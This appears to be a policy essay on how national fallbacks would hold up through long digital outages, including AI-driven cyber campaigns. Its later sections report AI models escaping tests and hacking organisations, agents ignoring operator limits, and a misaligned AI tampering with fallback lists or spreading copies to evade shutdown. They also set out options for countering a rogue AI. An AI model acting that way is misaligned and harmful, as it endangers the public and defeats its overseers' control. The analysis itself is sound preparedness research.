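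There is good reason to simulate failures in machinery that could explode or spoil its contents, but less reason to do so for paperwork. A supermarket could run one shop from a printed price list on a quiet day, and a town could pay ten volunteers by hand, with the computers ready to take over. Staff at the Kansas City Reserve Bank used to do something similar when they rebuilt records in a salt mine.

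American researchers have also shown that they can run a test on real equipment if they keep it away from customers. In November 2018 the defence research agency DARPA had utility engineers and cybersecurity specialists spend about a week restarting a small grid on Plum Island, New York, while a hostile team attacked it. This was much closer to a real recovery than GridEx, but the island had no town, so the exercise could not test how people would get food during an outage.

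### Spain and Portugal, April 2025

The blackout of 28 April 2025 cut power to almost all of mainland Spain and Portugal within seconds. Rescuers helped about 35,000 passengers off stranded trains, underground railways stopped, and traffic lights went dark. In Spain, card payments fell by about half.

Telephone and internet services failed more gradually. Cloudflare, a company that handles a large share of the world's web traffic, saw Portuguese traffic drop by about half at once and by about 90% within five hours. In Spain, traffic was down about 60% at first and about 80% later. Much of the later decline probably came from batteries running out at phone masts. The 2010 German forecast that mobile networks would fail within minutes seems to have been too pessimistic, but officials who wait until evening to send instructions by phone would still miss most of the public.

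At least eight people died, seven of them in Spain. Three were members of one family in Galicia who breathed fumes from a generator they were running at home. Other deaths involved a candle fire and home medical equipment that lost power. Fallbacks such as generators and candles can kill people who have never been shown how to use them, so a government that advises households to prepare has to include warnings about these dangers.

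Portugal restored its transmission grid in about 12 hours and Spain in just under 16. Recovery was quick because France and Morocco could send electricity across the border, some hydroelectric stations could start without outside power, and the lines and power stations were mostly undamaged. ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, traced the collapse to a cascade of excessive voltages, and Spanish investigators found no sign of a cyberattack. Engineers could also trust their instrument readings. If an intruder had been altering those readings, engineers would have had to check each substation before connecting it, and some areas might have gone dark again.

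### Iran, February to May 2026

Iran's failure lasted much longer. Its own government cut the country off from the global internet for 88 days during the war, according to *The Internet as a Tool of Wartime Governance in Iran* (Amjadi, 2026). It was the second national shutdown of the year. Traffic stayed below 1% of its earlier level from 28 February and had recovered to only 40% of the year's peak by 26 May, according to *Bitcoin Activity in Iran Recovered Above 75% of Baseline During Shutdown* (EconoTimes, 2026). EconoTimes is a minor financial site, but its dates fit the 88 days.

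Iranians still had digital systems during the three-month internet shutdown. Iran has spent years building a domestic network so that banks, public offices and local apps can work without foreign links, and parts of it kept running. Measurements of traffic to and from the outside world would miss most of that activity. The shutdown also did not cause the power grid, shop tills or company databases to fail. The closest comparison is therefore a country whose undersea cables have been cut. Finland plans for that case by keeping critical data inside the country, and Iran's experience suggests that this approach can keep some essential services going for months.

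Long disruptions still hurt online businesses and people whose income depended on a steady connection, according to Iran International's *اختلال گسترده اینترنت؛ «باز چه خوابی برای ما دیده‌اند؟»* (2026). Some approved groups had unrestricted access, and others paid large sums for it illegally. In June, users told Habibinia (2026), in *This is how post-war internet in Iran looks*, that connections had become even slower and that Instagram and TikTok were hard to reach even with software for getting around censorship.

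The war makes it impossible to say how much of Iran's economic damage came from the shutdown. The outlets reporting on it also rely heavily on messages from users, who are more likely to write when something is wrong. One user wrote from Tehran in August that the phone signal and the internet disappear a while after the power goes off, which matches the evidence from Spain and Portugal.

### The United States, November 2026

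On Friday 13 November 2026, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) stopped departures at every American airport. A communications fault had affected all the centres that guide aircraft between airports, according to ABC News' *Nationwide ground stop lifted after more than 4 hours* (2026). Thousands of flights were cancelled. ABC reported that the stop lasted more than four hours, while CBS reported about five.

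That evening, Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy blamed the failure on old, overloaded equipment and asked Congress for billions of dollars to replace it, according to ABC News' *FAA ground stop live updates* (2026). CBS News' *FAA lifts nationwide ground stop that disrupted thousands of flights* (2026) cited unnamed sources who said a network update had caused a reboot and a crash. Both explanations could be right, since an update can overload old equipment. By Sunday, Duffy wanted to be certain of the cause before making broad fixes, according to the Associated Press' *Transportation head vows to find 'root cause' of ground stop* (2026).

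Some people suspected an attack by AI. *Duffy Provides Update on Investigation Into FAA Ground Stop* (Arcand, 2026) reports that Duffy ruled that out on 17 November, while the investigation was still going on. CISA's Nick Andersen was more careful, saying that his agency had found no sign of malicious activity. A National Security Agency communications system also went down in the same few days as the Microsoft and bank outages. Websites that described all these failures as one collapse went well beyond the evidence.

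Andersen used the outages to argue for resilience whatever the cause. Starks (2026), in *Cyberattack or no, parade of tech outages highlight need for resilient systems*, quotes him as saying that "people just care about the outcomes", such as clean water and groceries on the shelves. Andersen was promoting his agency's new strategy, but his argument is reasonable for customers. The cause still matters a great deal to engineers, because an intruder may remain in the system after the repair.

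The FAA's fallback was to ground flights, which kept passengers safe and gave technicians time. This worked because travellers can postpone their trips. Water companies and dialysis clinics cannot safely suspend service, and grocers can do so for only a few days, so they all need a way to keep working during repairs.

### Has any country practised for weeks?

No published exercise appears to have made a whole country, or even a large part of one, work without digital systems for weeks. The Swiss exercise lasted long enough but took place among crisis teams. The Plum Island exercise used real equipment but lasted about a week and did not serve the public. Participants in Finland's national cyber exercise for municipalities and logistics operators spent five days at a university in February 2026, according to Jamk University of Applied Sciences' *National cyber security exercise strengthened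 the competence of municipal and logistics operators* (2026). Armed forces or intelligence agencies may have done more in secret, but a secret exercise could hardly have involved thousands of shops, and it would have taught their staff nothing.

Organisers can make a three-day game cover a month by skipping ahead in the scenario. Players can then decide who should get the remaining diesel on day 20, but they don't experience problems that build up gradually, such as a home care list that has been wrong since day 10, a drawer of unpaid cheques, or staff who have started making mistakes after working by hand for 12 hours a day. Spain and Portugal restored power before such problems could develop.

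The best evidence on those weeks comes from companies that were forced to work without their digital systems, such as Bakker Logistics and the Co-op, but both could still use working banks, telephones and fuel suppliers.

Ukraine has lived through a much longer crisis, with repeated attacks on its power grid. Finland's supply agency, Huoltovarmuuskeskus, studied it and concluded in *Ukrainan opit Suomen huoltovarmuudelle* (2026) that stocks and backup systems alone do not keep a society working in a long crisis. Daily life, businesses and essential services have to continue too. Ukraine has had foreign aid and, for most of the war, working banks and phone networks, so even its experience doesn't show how a country would manage if those failed together.

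## Could an AI-driven cyber campaign outlast the buffers?

No country has lived through a long failure of everything at once, so the best substitute is to compare how long each buffer lasts with how long repairs might take. Sorted by length, the main buffers are:

| Length | Buffer | What it also needs |
|---|---|---|
| About 24 hours | Battery of a Spanish card terminal | A working till and scales |
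| 2 days | Emergency power at most German food warehouses that have it (2010) | A record of where the goods are |
| 72 hours | Household supplies advised in Finland and Britain | People who have stored them, including the water |
| 1 week | Swedish household supplies, cash at home and offline card payments | Open shops with something to sell |
| 2 weeks | Essential services in Sweden working mainly on their own resources | Staff who can do the work without computers |
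| 61 to 90 days of use | EU emergency oil stocks | Refineries and pipelines |
| 2 to 4 months | Swiss food stocks | Warehouses and lorries |
| 4.5 to 5 months | Swiss and Finnish fuel stocks | Fuel terminals and tankers |
| 9 months | Finnish grain | Mills and bakeries |
| 12 months (undated figure) | Finnish medicines | Prescription records |

The longest-lasting buffers are bulk goods, while most of the short ones are ways of getting goods to people. Some of the short ones are easy to refill. A Swedish card regains its full offline limit after one online approval, so a data link that worked for a few hours each week might keep card payments going for months. A generator's fuel tank is harder to refill because it needs a tanker delivery.

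Repairs after real attacks have taken from days to months. Most of Coop's Swedish shops were still shut after two days, Bakker Logistics was without its warehouse software for a week, and the British Co-op needed about two weeks to restore service. Marks & Spencer expected work on its background systems to take roughly six months. All four could call on outside specialists who were not needed everywhere else at the same time.

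### When repairs and new attacks balance

In a campaign, attackers would keep disabling systems while defenders restored others. A simple calculation shows how this could prevent a full recovery, but it is only illustrative because nobody has measured the rates of disruption and repair for a whole country.

Suppose that each week defenders restore a share r of the disabled systems and attackers disable a share a of the working ones. If D is the share now disabled, then:

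next week's D = D + a(1 − D) − rD

D stops changing when new losses equal repairs, so that a(1 − D) = rD. This gives:

D = a/(a + r)

Suppose a country has 1,000 important systems, 600 of them disabled, and that r is 0.10 and a is 0.05. In the first week, defenders restore 60 systems and attackers disable 20 of the 400 that still work, which leaves 560 down. The improvement shrinks each week and stops when about a third of the systems are down, because defenders then restore about 33 a week and attackers disable as many. If r were 0.30, the disabled share would settle at one seventh.

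If the attacks stopped altogether, the disabled share would fall from 60% to 10% in about 17 weeks at r = 0.10, or in five weeks at r = 0.30. Seventeen weeks is about as long as the largest Swiss food stocks would last. If the attacks continued at a = 0.05, neither repair rate would bring the share down to 10%. Defenders would need r = 0.45, nine times the attack rate.

Halving the attack rate and doubling the repair rate lead to the same final disabled share, but faster repair gets there sooner. Starting again from r = 0.10 and a = 0.05, either change lowers the final share from a third to a fifth. The disabled share takes about ten weeks to fall from 60% to 30% if the attack rate is halved, and about five if the repair rate is doubled.

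The calculation gives equal weight to a power station's control system and a florist's website. It also assumes that defenders fix more systems when more are broken, but a country has only so many engineers, so repairs after a very broad attack would probably start more slowly than the calculation implies. Persistence would make things worse by raising a, but defenders who rebuild a system properly may make it harder to attack, which would lower a over time.

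### How far a stock stretches

Stocks last longer if people use less than normal and some deliveries still arrive. A stock that covers B days of normal use lasts:

B/(u − s) days

u is the share of normal use that continues, and s is the share of normal supply that still arrives. If rationing cuts use to 80% and half the usual deliveries get through, a 90-day stock has to cover only 30% of normal use each day, so it lasts 300 days. With the same rationing and no deliveries, it lasts about 112 days. If s is at least as large as u, the stock never runs out.

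The two formulas can be combined, though only roughly. Suppose a delivery needs three working systems, one each at the supplier, the haulier and the shop, and attacks hit them independently. If a third of each type is down, the share of deliveries that gets through is:

2/3 × 2/3 × 2/3 ≈ 0.30

With use at 80%, a 90-day stock would then last 180 days, but a two-week stock would last only 28. If just one seventh of each type were down, about 63% of deliveries would get through and the 90-day stock would last well over a year.

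Paper fallbacks could make the stock last longer even before any computers are repaired. If clerks using printed lists could raise deliveries from 30% to 50% of normal, the 90-day stock would last 300 days instead of 180.

The stretching rule holds only if people can cut their use and the stock can be released fast enough. A diabetic can't safely take 80% of an insulin dose. In the 300-day example, the stock must supply 30% of normal use every day. The US oil reserve was designed to supply about 22% of American consumption, but its pumps and pipelines could probably deliver only about half of that.

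### What AI does for attackers

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, estimates the length of the hacking tasks that AI models can complete 80% of the time, measured by how long a human expert would need. In November 2025, it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, it had shortened the estimated doubling time to 4.7 months, and two models released that spring then beat that trend, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* They did so well on the longest tasks, which would take an expert up to 12 hours, that the test could not measure their limit.

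AISI also builds simulated networks for AI models to attack. In April an AI model completed one of these simulated attacks for the first time. The target was a small, weakly defended company, and the attack would take a human expert about 20 hours. A later version of the same model also completed a simulated attack on industrial controls in three of ten attempts.

The hardest network so far has stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models broke through it in every completed run without human help. The newer model typically did this for $168, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*.

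A cheap attack could be repeated against thousands of companies, which would raise *a*. But the simulated network had no security staff to notice the intruder and respond. AISI had also switched off the safeguards that normally make these AI models refuse such work, and a setup mistake gave them more access than intended. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) thinks it is possible, "perhaps likely", that the latest AI models could break into some British company networks, especially those without basic protections. It also expects that defenders could detect such attacks.

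Tests on real software support the same conclusion. The security firm Irregular found that GPT-6 Astra solved 39% of its hard challenges, compared with 17% for an earlier OpenAI model, but neither solved any in the top tier. Astra was the first model OpenAI rated "Critical", its highest risk level, which applies to AI models that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems without human help. SecurityWeek reports that, in OpenAI's own tests, Astra refused 91.5% of attempts to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, up from 59% for its predecessor.

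Such safeguards do little once similar abilities reach open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the best open-weight models four to seven months behind the leading closed models in mid-2026, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. The open-weight models were also much cheaper to run.

At least one criminal campaign has already used such a model. On 31 August 2026, a single operator set a few hundred AI agents to work on recently disclosed flaws in a print-management program, as Ezra and Zhang (2026) recount in *The Exploit Was the Bottleneck*, published by the investment firm a16z. The agents broke into their first real victim in under four hours and ignored an instruction to leave 28 countries alone. The security company GreyNoise eventually counted 395 affected organisations in 48 countries,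 half of them schools. The attack relied on a single product, though, and a campaign against a whole economy would have to get through many different ones.

AI models have also attacked real organisations when nobody wanted them to. In July OpenAI disclosed that its models had left a test and hacked another company (ABC News, *OpenAI says rogue AI models broke free from human control*, 2026). A week later Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations (ABC News, *Anthropic says its AI models escaped test and hacked 3 organizations*, 2026). Google and Meta had similar cases.

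AISI also had an incident, which it describes in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). Its agents took sustained action against real people during a test. AISI paused its riskiest tests and had resumed most of its work by October. None of these incidents appears to have stopped an essential service. But they make it harder to dismiss the possibility of a campaign that no person ordered, which might leave no one to negotiate with or deter.

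So far, attacks have not increased as much as these results might suggest. The Record reported in both September and November that it saw no sign yet of attacks rising to match the surge in newly found flaws. *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* (Poireault, 2026) reported that attackers had used only about 1% of the flaws AI had discovered, but that figure dates from July, before the print-management campaign. By the end of September, *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (Google Threat Intelligence Group, 2026) concluded that AI was measurably changing the pace of exploitation as well as discovery.

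### What AI does for defenders

Defenders can use the same abilities to find flaws before attackers do. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the company and about 50 partners used an unreleased AI model to find more than 10,000 serious flaws in important software in about a month. Fixing them was slower. Of 530 serious flaws that Anthropic had reported to open-source maintainers, 75 had a fix by late May. Fixes took two weeks on average, and some maintainers, many of them volunteers, asked Anthropic to slow down.

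Many of those reports were recent, so the maintainers probably went on to fix more than 75. But the security company VulnCheck reviewed the project's figures after five months and found many discrepancies, and only a small fraction of the findings had been published. It still considered AI very useful for finding flaws. Large software makers seem to be coping better than volunteers. The team behind Linux, the operating system on many of the world's servers, fixed more than 1,000 flaws in one month that autumn.

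A software fix protects an organisation only after that organisation installs it. *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody’s Finds* (Poireault, 2026) covers a Moody's report that found organisations take a median of 87 days to fix flaws that attackers are known to be using. At a steady pace, they would fix only about 5% of the remaining flaws each week. Companies would surely move faster in a national emergency, but a restored computer that still had the flaw could fail again the same day. The NCSC now wants organisations to install fixes for internet-facing systems within hours.

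Even that may be too slow. *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a programmer whose AI agents worked out how to exploit a flaw from little more than a rumour, before the public fix was available.

Another approach is to prove mathematically that a program lacks certain kinds of flaw. This used to take experts years. In October 2026, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* reported that its AI model Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries, the shared building blocks of many programs. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, welcome such work but point out that a proof covers only the properties someone chose to specify, and only a simplified description of the program. They work for a company that sells verification, though their point is standard. A proof also can't stop an intruder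 with a stolen password, and in most of the summer's incidents the AI models got in by simple means such as reusing exposed passwords.

Nearly all this evidence concerns preventing break-ins, which would lower a. Much less of it addresses whether AI can speed up restoration. AI could presumably help engineers read logs, compare backups and rewrite damaged settings. But staff at Marks & Spencer had to work inside a protected data centre, and the Co-op had to rebuild key equipment. A company that had disconnected its own network might also be unable to reach a cloud-based AI service.

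### Which side gains more?

The NCSC has published arguments for both sides. In September one of its technology chiefs, Dave Chismon, argued that attackers can use AI more freely than defenders. An attacker's program can detect at once whether a break-in has worked, and attackers lose little when an attempt fails. Defenders have no such clear signal, and a bad fix to a live system can cause the outage they are trying to prevent, so a person has to weigh each step. Martin (2026) reports in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that Chismon thought automated defence was not yet ready to rely on.

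Former American officials described the same dilemma to Matthews after the outages of November 2026. Theresa Payton, who ran White House technology under George W. Bush, said organisations had to either fix flaws "at machine speed" and risk breaking essential systems, or leave those systems exposed. Cynthia Kaiser, formerly of the FBI, blamed hurried updates for some of the outages. If she is right, some of a country's repairs would disable more systems.

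The NCSC said in its annual report, published six weeks after Chismon's article, that the "structural advantage will remain with defenders". Defenders own their networks, can monitor and change them, and can decide what counts as normal behaviour. The government is spending £60 million on the first phase of Cyber Shield, a national network of AI agents to detect and block attacks. But *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that the agency also called the defenders' advantage "not a given". The agency thought it "highly likely" that AI-powered malware would feature in a ransomware attack on critical British infrastructure by 2028.

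These positions are compatible if Chismon is describing the present and the annual report is describing a future in which organisations have done the work. An 87-day median suggests many haven't. For the next year or two, attackers will probably gain more from AI than defenders, because they can use a new model as soon as they get it, while defenders have to test fixes, train staff and replace old equipment.

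In the earlier example, a third of systems stayed down. If AI doubled both the attack rate and the repair rate, the share would still settle at a third, but sooner. If AI doubled only the attack rate, half would stay down. Under the same assumptions about deliveries, only one in eight would get through, and a 90-day stock used at 80% of the normal rate would last about 133 days.

Disruption from a single ransomware attack can already outlast household supplies or two weeks of fallback work, so an AI-driven campaign would not have to be very severe to do the same. It would outlast months of stored grain or fuel only if the attack rate were very high or the goods could not be taken out of storage.

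Governments may have little time to extend the short buffers. The NCSC expects that in 2027 open-weight AI models will match the abilities seen in AISI's hardest test. Sweden plans to begin basic training for its new civil rescue conscripts that same year.

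## How much harm from such a campaign would these programs prevent?

If a third of a country's digital systems were down, the harm would depend on which third. Losing online shops and advertising firms might kill nobody, but losing waterworks and hospitals could kill people within days. The fallbacks are also much better for some needs than for others:

| Need | What helps most | For how long | What it leaves uncovered |
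|---|---|---|---|
| Payment | Offline cards, cash at home, Finland's backup accounts | About a week; longer if one bank fails | Unpaid wages, false balances, several failed banks |
| Food | Household stores, then large stocks and paper rationing | Days at home, months in storage | Milling, transport, empty cupboards |
| Medicine and hospitals | A month's prescriptions at home, company stocks, generators | A month for tablets; days for a generator without new fuel | Dialysis, refrigerated drugs, altered records |
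| Water | Bottles at home, pumps that staff can run by hand | Up to a week | Most homes, which have stored very little |
| Heat and power | Generators, warm bedding, heated public buildings | As long as diesel arrives | Most homes and businesses |
| Public order | Radio, door-to-door visits, rationing that people think is fair | Unknown | Rumours and looting |

A payment failure does the least direct harm, because shops still have food and can sell it on credit. A failure of the food supply leaves the most time to respond. *Assessing the Impact of Catastrophic Electricity Loss on the Food Supply Chain* (Blouin, Herwix and colleagues, 2024) presents a model that links the power grid, fuel, the internet, transport and workers. It suggests that a cyberattack on the US grid would badly disrupt food supplies, but that fair distribution might prevent famine. Widespread famine could follow if the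 grid took a year to recover, as it might after a nuclear explosion high in the atmosphere. After a cyberattack, then, paper rationing could matter more than the size of food stocks. Blouin and colleagues tested the model against Venezuela's 2019 blackouts, which are weak evidence for how a much longer failure would affect a richer country.

Those blackouts also show how quickly the other needs become urgent. VICE News' *This is what life is like in Venezuela* describes Luisa Changir, a diabetic in Caracas who had no water because the pumps had stopped and was using insulin that had not stayed cold. A month's supply of tablets would protect someone with high blood pressure through such a failure, but it would not help a dialysis patient, who needs a machine, electricity and a great deal of clean water several times a week.

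Water systems and hospitals depend so heavily on electricity that separate plans for each have limited effect. *A Review of Community-Centric Power System Resilience* (2025) cites research in which the return of power accounted for 89% of the recovery of water systems, 93% for telecommunications and 77% for hospitals. It also covers a study in which small local power sources near pumping stations improved a water system's resilience by about 13%. The gain is modest, but a generator at the waterworks probably protects more people than further advice to store water, because few households have enough bottled water for even three days.

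Public order has received the least planning. Looters hit at least 500 shops in Maracaibo during Venezuela's first 2019 blackout, according to a trade federation quoted in Deccan Herald's *Blackouts savage Venezuela's tattered economy*. Retailers then ordered less because they feared more looting and their refrigeration had broken down. Venezuela was already very poor and bitterly divided, so a Swedish or Finnish town might behave differently. But if looting did occur, paper price lists wouldn't help shops sell food once their windows were smashed and their stock was gone.

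### One country offline for a week

If Sweden lost its data links for a week but electricity, tills and local computers kept working, the programs would probably prevent most of the harm. People could buy food, medicine and fuel by card or with cash kept at home, and shops could reorder by standard delivery. Much of the lost trade would return afterwards, since people can postpone purchases such as sofas by a week.

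The worst harm would come from failed emergency calls and from hospitals losing access to records stored on remote computers. Stockpiling tinned food and banknotes wouldn't help with either. The ambulance service's separate radio network would help crews talk to one another, but a patient at home would still have to send a neighbour for help.

The same week would be harder in the United States, which has no public plan for a national card failure. Americans would depend on the cash in their wallets and on how much credit each shop would give them.

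### One region under attack for months

In a longer campaign against one region, the shortest buffers would run out repeatedly. A family with a week's food could get through one bad week a month indefinitely if it could restock in between, but it would have no food for the second of two bad weeks in a row.

The region's neighbours would still have working shops, hospitals and engineers. They could take dialysis patients, fly in banknotes as the Federal Reserve did for Puerto Rico, and lend repair crews. Sweden's plan for three months of disruption suits this case best, because under it organisations are expected to cut back after the first two weeks and share what is left. The programs could prevent a large share of the deaths here, but much less of the economic damage. Postponed operations would pile up, and small firms would close before their systems came back.

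*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that a severe disruption caused by AI doesn't automatically become a global catastrophe, because alternative suppliers, emergency institutions and fallback procedures can contain it. A failure could spread through the links between sectors, but it won't necessarily do so. On this view, a region that can feed itself for two months using paper records also protects its neighbours, since they don't have to deplete their own food supplies to help.

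### Many countries at once

If the attacks hit many countries at once, nobody would have spare crews to lend. Imports would stop, and a power company might wait a very long time for a foreign transformer. Most national plans assume that some trade continues, so they cover this case worst.

Much of the research on it comes from ALLFED, the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters, a small charity that studies how to feed people after a global catastrophe. Its researchers helped write *The Fragile State of Industrial Agriculture* (Moersdorf, Rivers and colleagues, 2023), which estimates how harvests would change if electricity failed worldwide and industry stopped with it. The paper lists coordinated cyberattacks as one possible cause, alongside solar storms, nuclear explosions high in the atmosphere and an extreme pandemic.

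They started with maps of where farmers grow wheat, maize, rice and soybeans, which supply 57% of the calories people eat. They then fitted a statistical model relating yields to fertiliser, pesticides, irrigation and machinery, allowing for climate and soil, and tested it on a fifth of the data, which they had set aside. Finally, they used the model to estimate yields as farmers lose these inputs. In the first year, electric irrigation pumps stop and farmers have only about a tenth of their usual fertiliser and pesticides, but stored fuel keeps the tractors running. From the second year, there is no fuel, fertiliser or pesticide, and cattle pull the ploughs.

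| Crop | Fall in yield, first year | Fall in yield, later years |
|---|---|---|
| Wheat | 37% | 48% |
| Maize | 30% | 48% |
| Rice | 32% | 35% |
| Soybeans | 15% | 42% |

The losses are largest where farming is most industrial. Parts of Central Europe could lose up to 75% of their yields, while African yields fall by about 26% on average. A wealthy country with good stocks could therefore lose a larger share of its harvest than a poor one.

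The real losses would probably be larger. Moersdorf and colleagues had no good worldwide data on seeds or on whether farmers could work without machines, and they expect most of the missing factors to increase the losses. In the model, rice yields rise by more than 10% without pesticides, which is plainly odd. The fuel assumption also looks generous. The world would have stored diesel equal to about 147 million tonnes of oil, and farming uses 111 million tonnes of oil products a year. If farming got all it needed, lorries would have to share the remaining 36 million tonnes.

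The world's food reserves would normally last four to seven months. As a rough illustration, suppose people cut their use to 80% of normal and every crop fell as much as wheat. The reserves would have to cover 17% of normal use in the first year and 28% after that:

first year: 12 × 0.17 ≈ 2 months of reserves used

time left after that: (4 − 2) ÷ 0.28 ≈ 7 months, or (7 − 2) ÷ 0.28 ≈ 18 months

The food would run out between 19 and 30 months after the disaster. People could make it last longer by eating maize and soybeans that now go to animals. But the estimate also assumes that all countries share their food, which is hard to believe.

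Jehn, Gajewski and colleagues (2025), in *Food trade disruption after global catastrophes*, put the later-year losses into a model of trade between countries. Most countries lost 25% to 50% of their imports of the main crops. The model is too optimistic because it reduces each country's exports by the same percentage as its harvest. Suppose a country grows 100 tonnes of wheat, eats 60 and exports 40. If its harvest falls to 60 tonnes, the model still has it export 24, leaving its own people short. A real government would more likely ban exports, and the countries that buy its wheat would get none.

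Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues (2021) are more hopeful about the total amount of food. In *Long-term cost-effectiveness of interventions for loss of electricity/industry*, they write that even pre-industrial yields of about 1.3 dry tonnes per hectare could feed everyone. But many people live far from the fields, and the lorries would have stopped. They suggest growing more food locally, pulling carts with animals and fitting ships with sails. ALLFED's researchers have also shown that people could turn a household oven into a wood-burning heater, and have studied generating electricity with cars that run on gas from wood. Both would be useful in a cold country without power, though burning wood indoors can poison people, as the generator did in Galicia.

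These estimates are an upper limit for a cyber campaign. A nuclear pulse can destroy large transformers, which take 12 to 24 months to replace. Malicious software often leaves equipment intact, so engineers could restore some power as soon as they regained control of it. The harvest figures would apply only if attackers destroyed equipment on a huge scale or kept attacking for years.

National programs could delay the harm from such a campaign but not prevent most of it. Finland's grain would feed people well into the next harvest. Sweden's planned stores of seed and fertiliser would be even more useful, because Moersdorf and colleagues see the first year as the time to build wagons, train animals and learn new ways to farm. A country that had stored only banknotes and a week's worth of tinned food would use them up long before its first poor harvest.

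### When the attacker can edit the list

The analysis so far depends little on who the attacker is, but an AI system that understood the fallbacks could also attack them. For example, it could delete people from a population register before officials printed it, or move a hospital to the bottom of the priority list for diesel.

American officials have begun to think about such an opponent. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four exercises that RAND ran with current and former officials and analysts, who played the president's security advisers. In the scenario, a cyberattack killed 26 people in Los Angeles. A week later, the players learned that AI agents acting on their own had spread through networks worldwide and begun to take over factories.

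The players wanted backup systems for finance, food and health care. In one exercise they pointed out that the AI would probably have compromised much of the telephone network, so they would need another channel they could trust. They disagreed about what to ask of the public. Some wanted civilians to destroy dangerous machines, while others feared that people would smash equipment needed for the recovery. Each exercise lasted only two hours, so it showed which backups the players wanted but provided no evidence that any of them would work.

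Besides comparing a list with an older printed copy, officials can check it against the real world. If 5% of the entries are false and a clerk visits 60 addresses chosen at random, the chance of finding at least one false entry is:

1 − 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 95%

An afternoon's walk could therefore expose widespread tampering. It would probably miss a handful of well-chosen changes, such as a wrong delivery address for insulin. To catch those, somebody who knows the hospital has to read the list, and warehouse staff have to count the important goods by hand.

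False messages are harder to counter because they work immediately. A convincing fake of a minister's voice could send thousands of people to a closed depot, or persuade them that the tap water was poisoned. Local officials whom residents know by sight could contradict it in person, so door-to-door visits are worth planning even where the phone network is excellent. No country covered here appears to have published a test of how well such visits work against a stream of fakes.

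### An attacker with little to lose

The Solarium Commission hoped that a good recovery plan would discourage attacks. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) extends the idea to AI systems that try to escape human control. Resilience would make a takeover harder to plan. It would also make a threat to shut down networks or power stations more believable, because leaders would know that people could survive the shutdown.

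A deterrent works on an attacker who compares gains with losses. Such an attacker would act only if:

pG > (1 − p)L

An attacker has a chance p of success, gains G from succeeding and loses L from failing. If G is 100 and L is 50, the attack is worthwhile only when p is above one third. Preparations that reduced p from 40% to 25% would therefore prevent it. This describes a government that fears retaliation reasonably well.

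The deterrence argument applies much less well to a misaligned AI system, one whose goals conflict with those of the people running it. If the system expected its developers to replace it next month anyway, it would have little to lose by trying. With L at 1, even a 1% chance of success would be enough. Gruetzemacher accepts that systems expecting replacement might take large risks, and that deterrence does not prevent accidents, such as many AI agents interacting too fast for anyone to intervene. The argument also assumes that the system knows about the preparations and believes in them. I would put very little weight on deterrence when deciding how much to spend.

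### What the time would be for

After an ordinary attack, fallbacks give engineers time to find the intruder and rebuild. Recovering from an AI system that had copied itself across many networks would take more work. Gruetzemacher describes two steps: cut the system off from the computers, networks and power it needs, then remove every copy before reconnecting anything. If people skipped the second step, the system would soon spread again. A copy might even lie dormant across thousands of home devices until the news reported that the restrictions had ended.

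Vermeer's RAND paper *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (2025), which Gruetzemacher reviewed, examines three extreme ways of fighting such a system. It covers only options that could reach the whole world and that the United States might carry out alone at short notice. It excludes simpler steps, such as cutting power to one data centre.

The most drastic option is to explode nuclear weapons in space so their electromagnetic pulse damages electronics on the ground. Covering the mainland United States with a strong pulse would take roughly 50 to 100 explosions. Ordinary building materials weaken the pulse, so many data centres might survive, while the power grid that people need might not. Other nuclear powers could also mistake the explosions for the start of a war.

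Another option is to shut down the internet. Officials could try to disable the system that directs traffic between networks, but they would need control of nearly all the largest network operators, many of them abroad. Attacking the directory that turns website names into numerical addresses looks more feasible, because twelve organisations run its central servers and nine of them are based in the United States. But local copies of the directory would keep most lookups working for about a day, and a capable AI could use the numerical addresses directly. Disconnecting the cables would require work at hundreds of sites, and networks would still send traffic by other routes.

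Vermeer's third option is to release other AI programs, either to use up the computing power the rogue system needs or to hunt it down. These might do less damage than the first two options, but nobody has built them, and people could lose control of them too. Vermeer concludes that none of the three options is likely to be reliable.

National preparedness matters most in an internet shutdown, because a government that ordered one would be subjecting its own people to the failure these programs plan for. Vermeer warns that a shutdown without preparation would do massive economic harm. A shutdown would also only contain the AI, so people would still have to find and remove the copies without using the internet. Sweden's leaders could cut data links for about a week before card payments started to fail. Nobody knows how long it would take to remove every copy, but a week seems optimistic.

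Gruetzemacher thinks leaders are more likely to order a necessary shutdown if they expect their people to survive it, and suggests starting preparations with food, where the research is furthest along. I think this is a better argument for preparedness than deterrence is, because it doesn't depend on how the AI responds. But leaders who think a shutdown is survivable might also order one on a false alarm.

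### Would the money do more good elsewhere?

Vermeer concludes that weak remedies make prevention more important. Companies are working on narrower remedies that wouldn't disrupt everyone else. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) reports that OpenAI wants fully automatic shutdown procedures for severe problems with its AI agents. But a powerful AI system runs across many machines, so it can't be shut down by unplugging just one.

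The case for spending on secure software, faster repair and safer AI is strong. Fixing a software flaw in advance prevents the harm it would have caused, while rationing only shares out the shortage. Faster repair shortens the time that existing stocks have to last. *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try* adds that defences able to stop a superintelligent system would work whether it was acting alone or on the orders of a hostile state or company. Research that makes AI systems follow their developers' wishes would not stop a developer with bad intentions.

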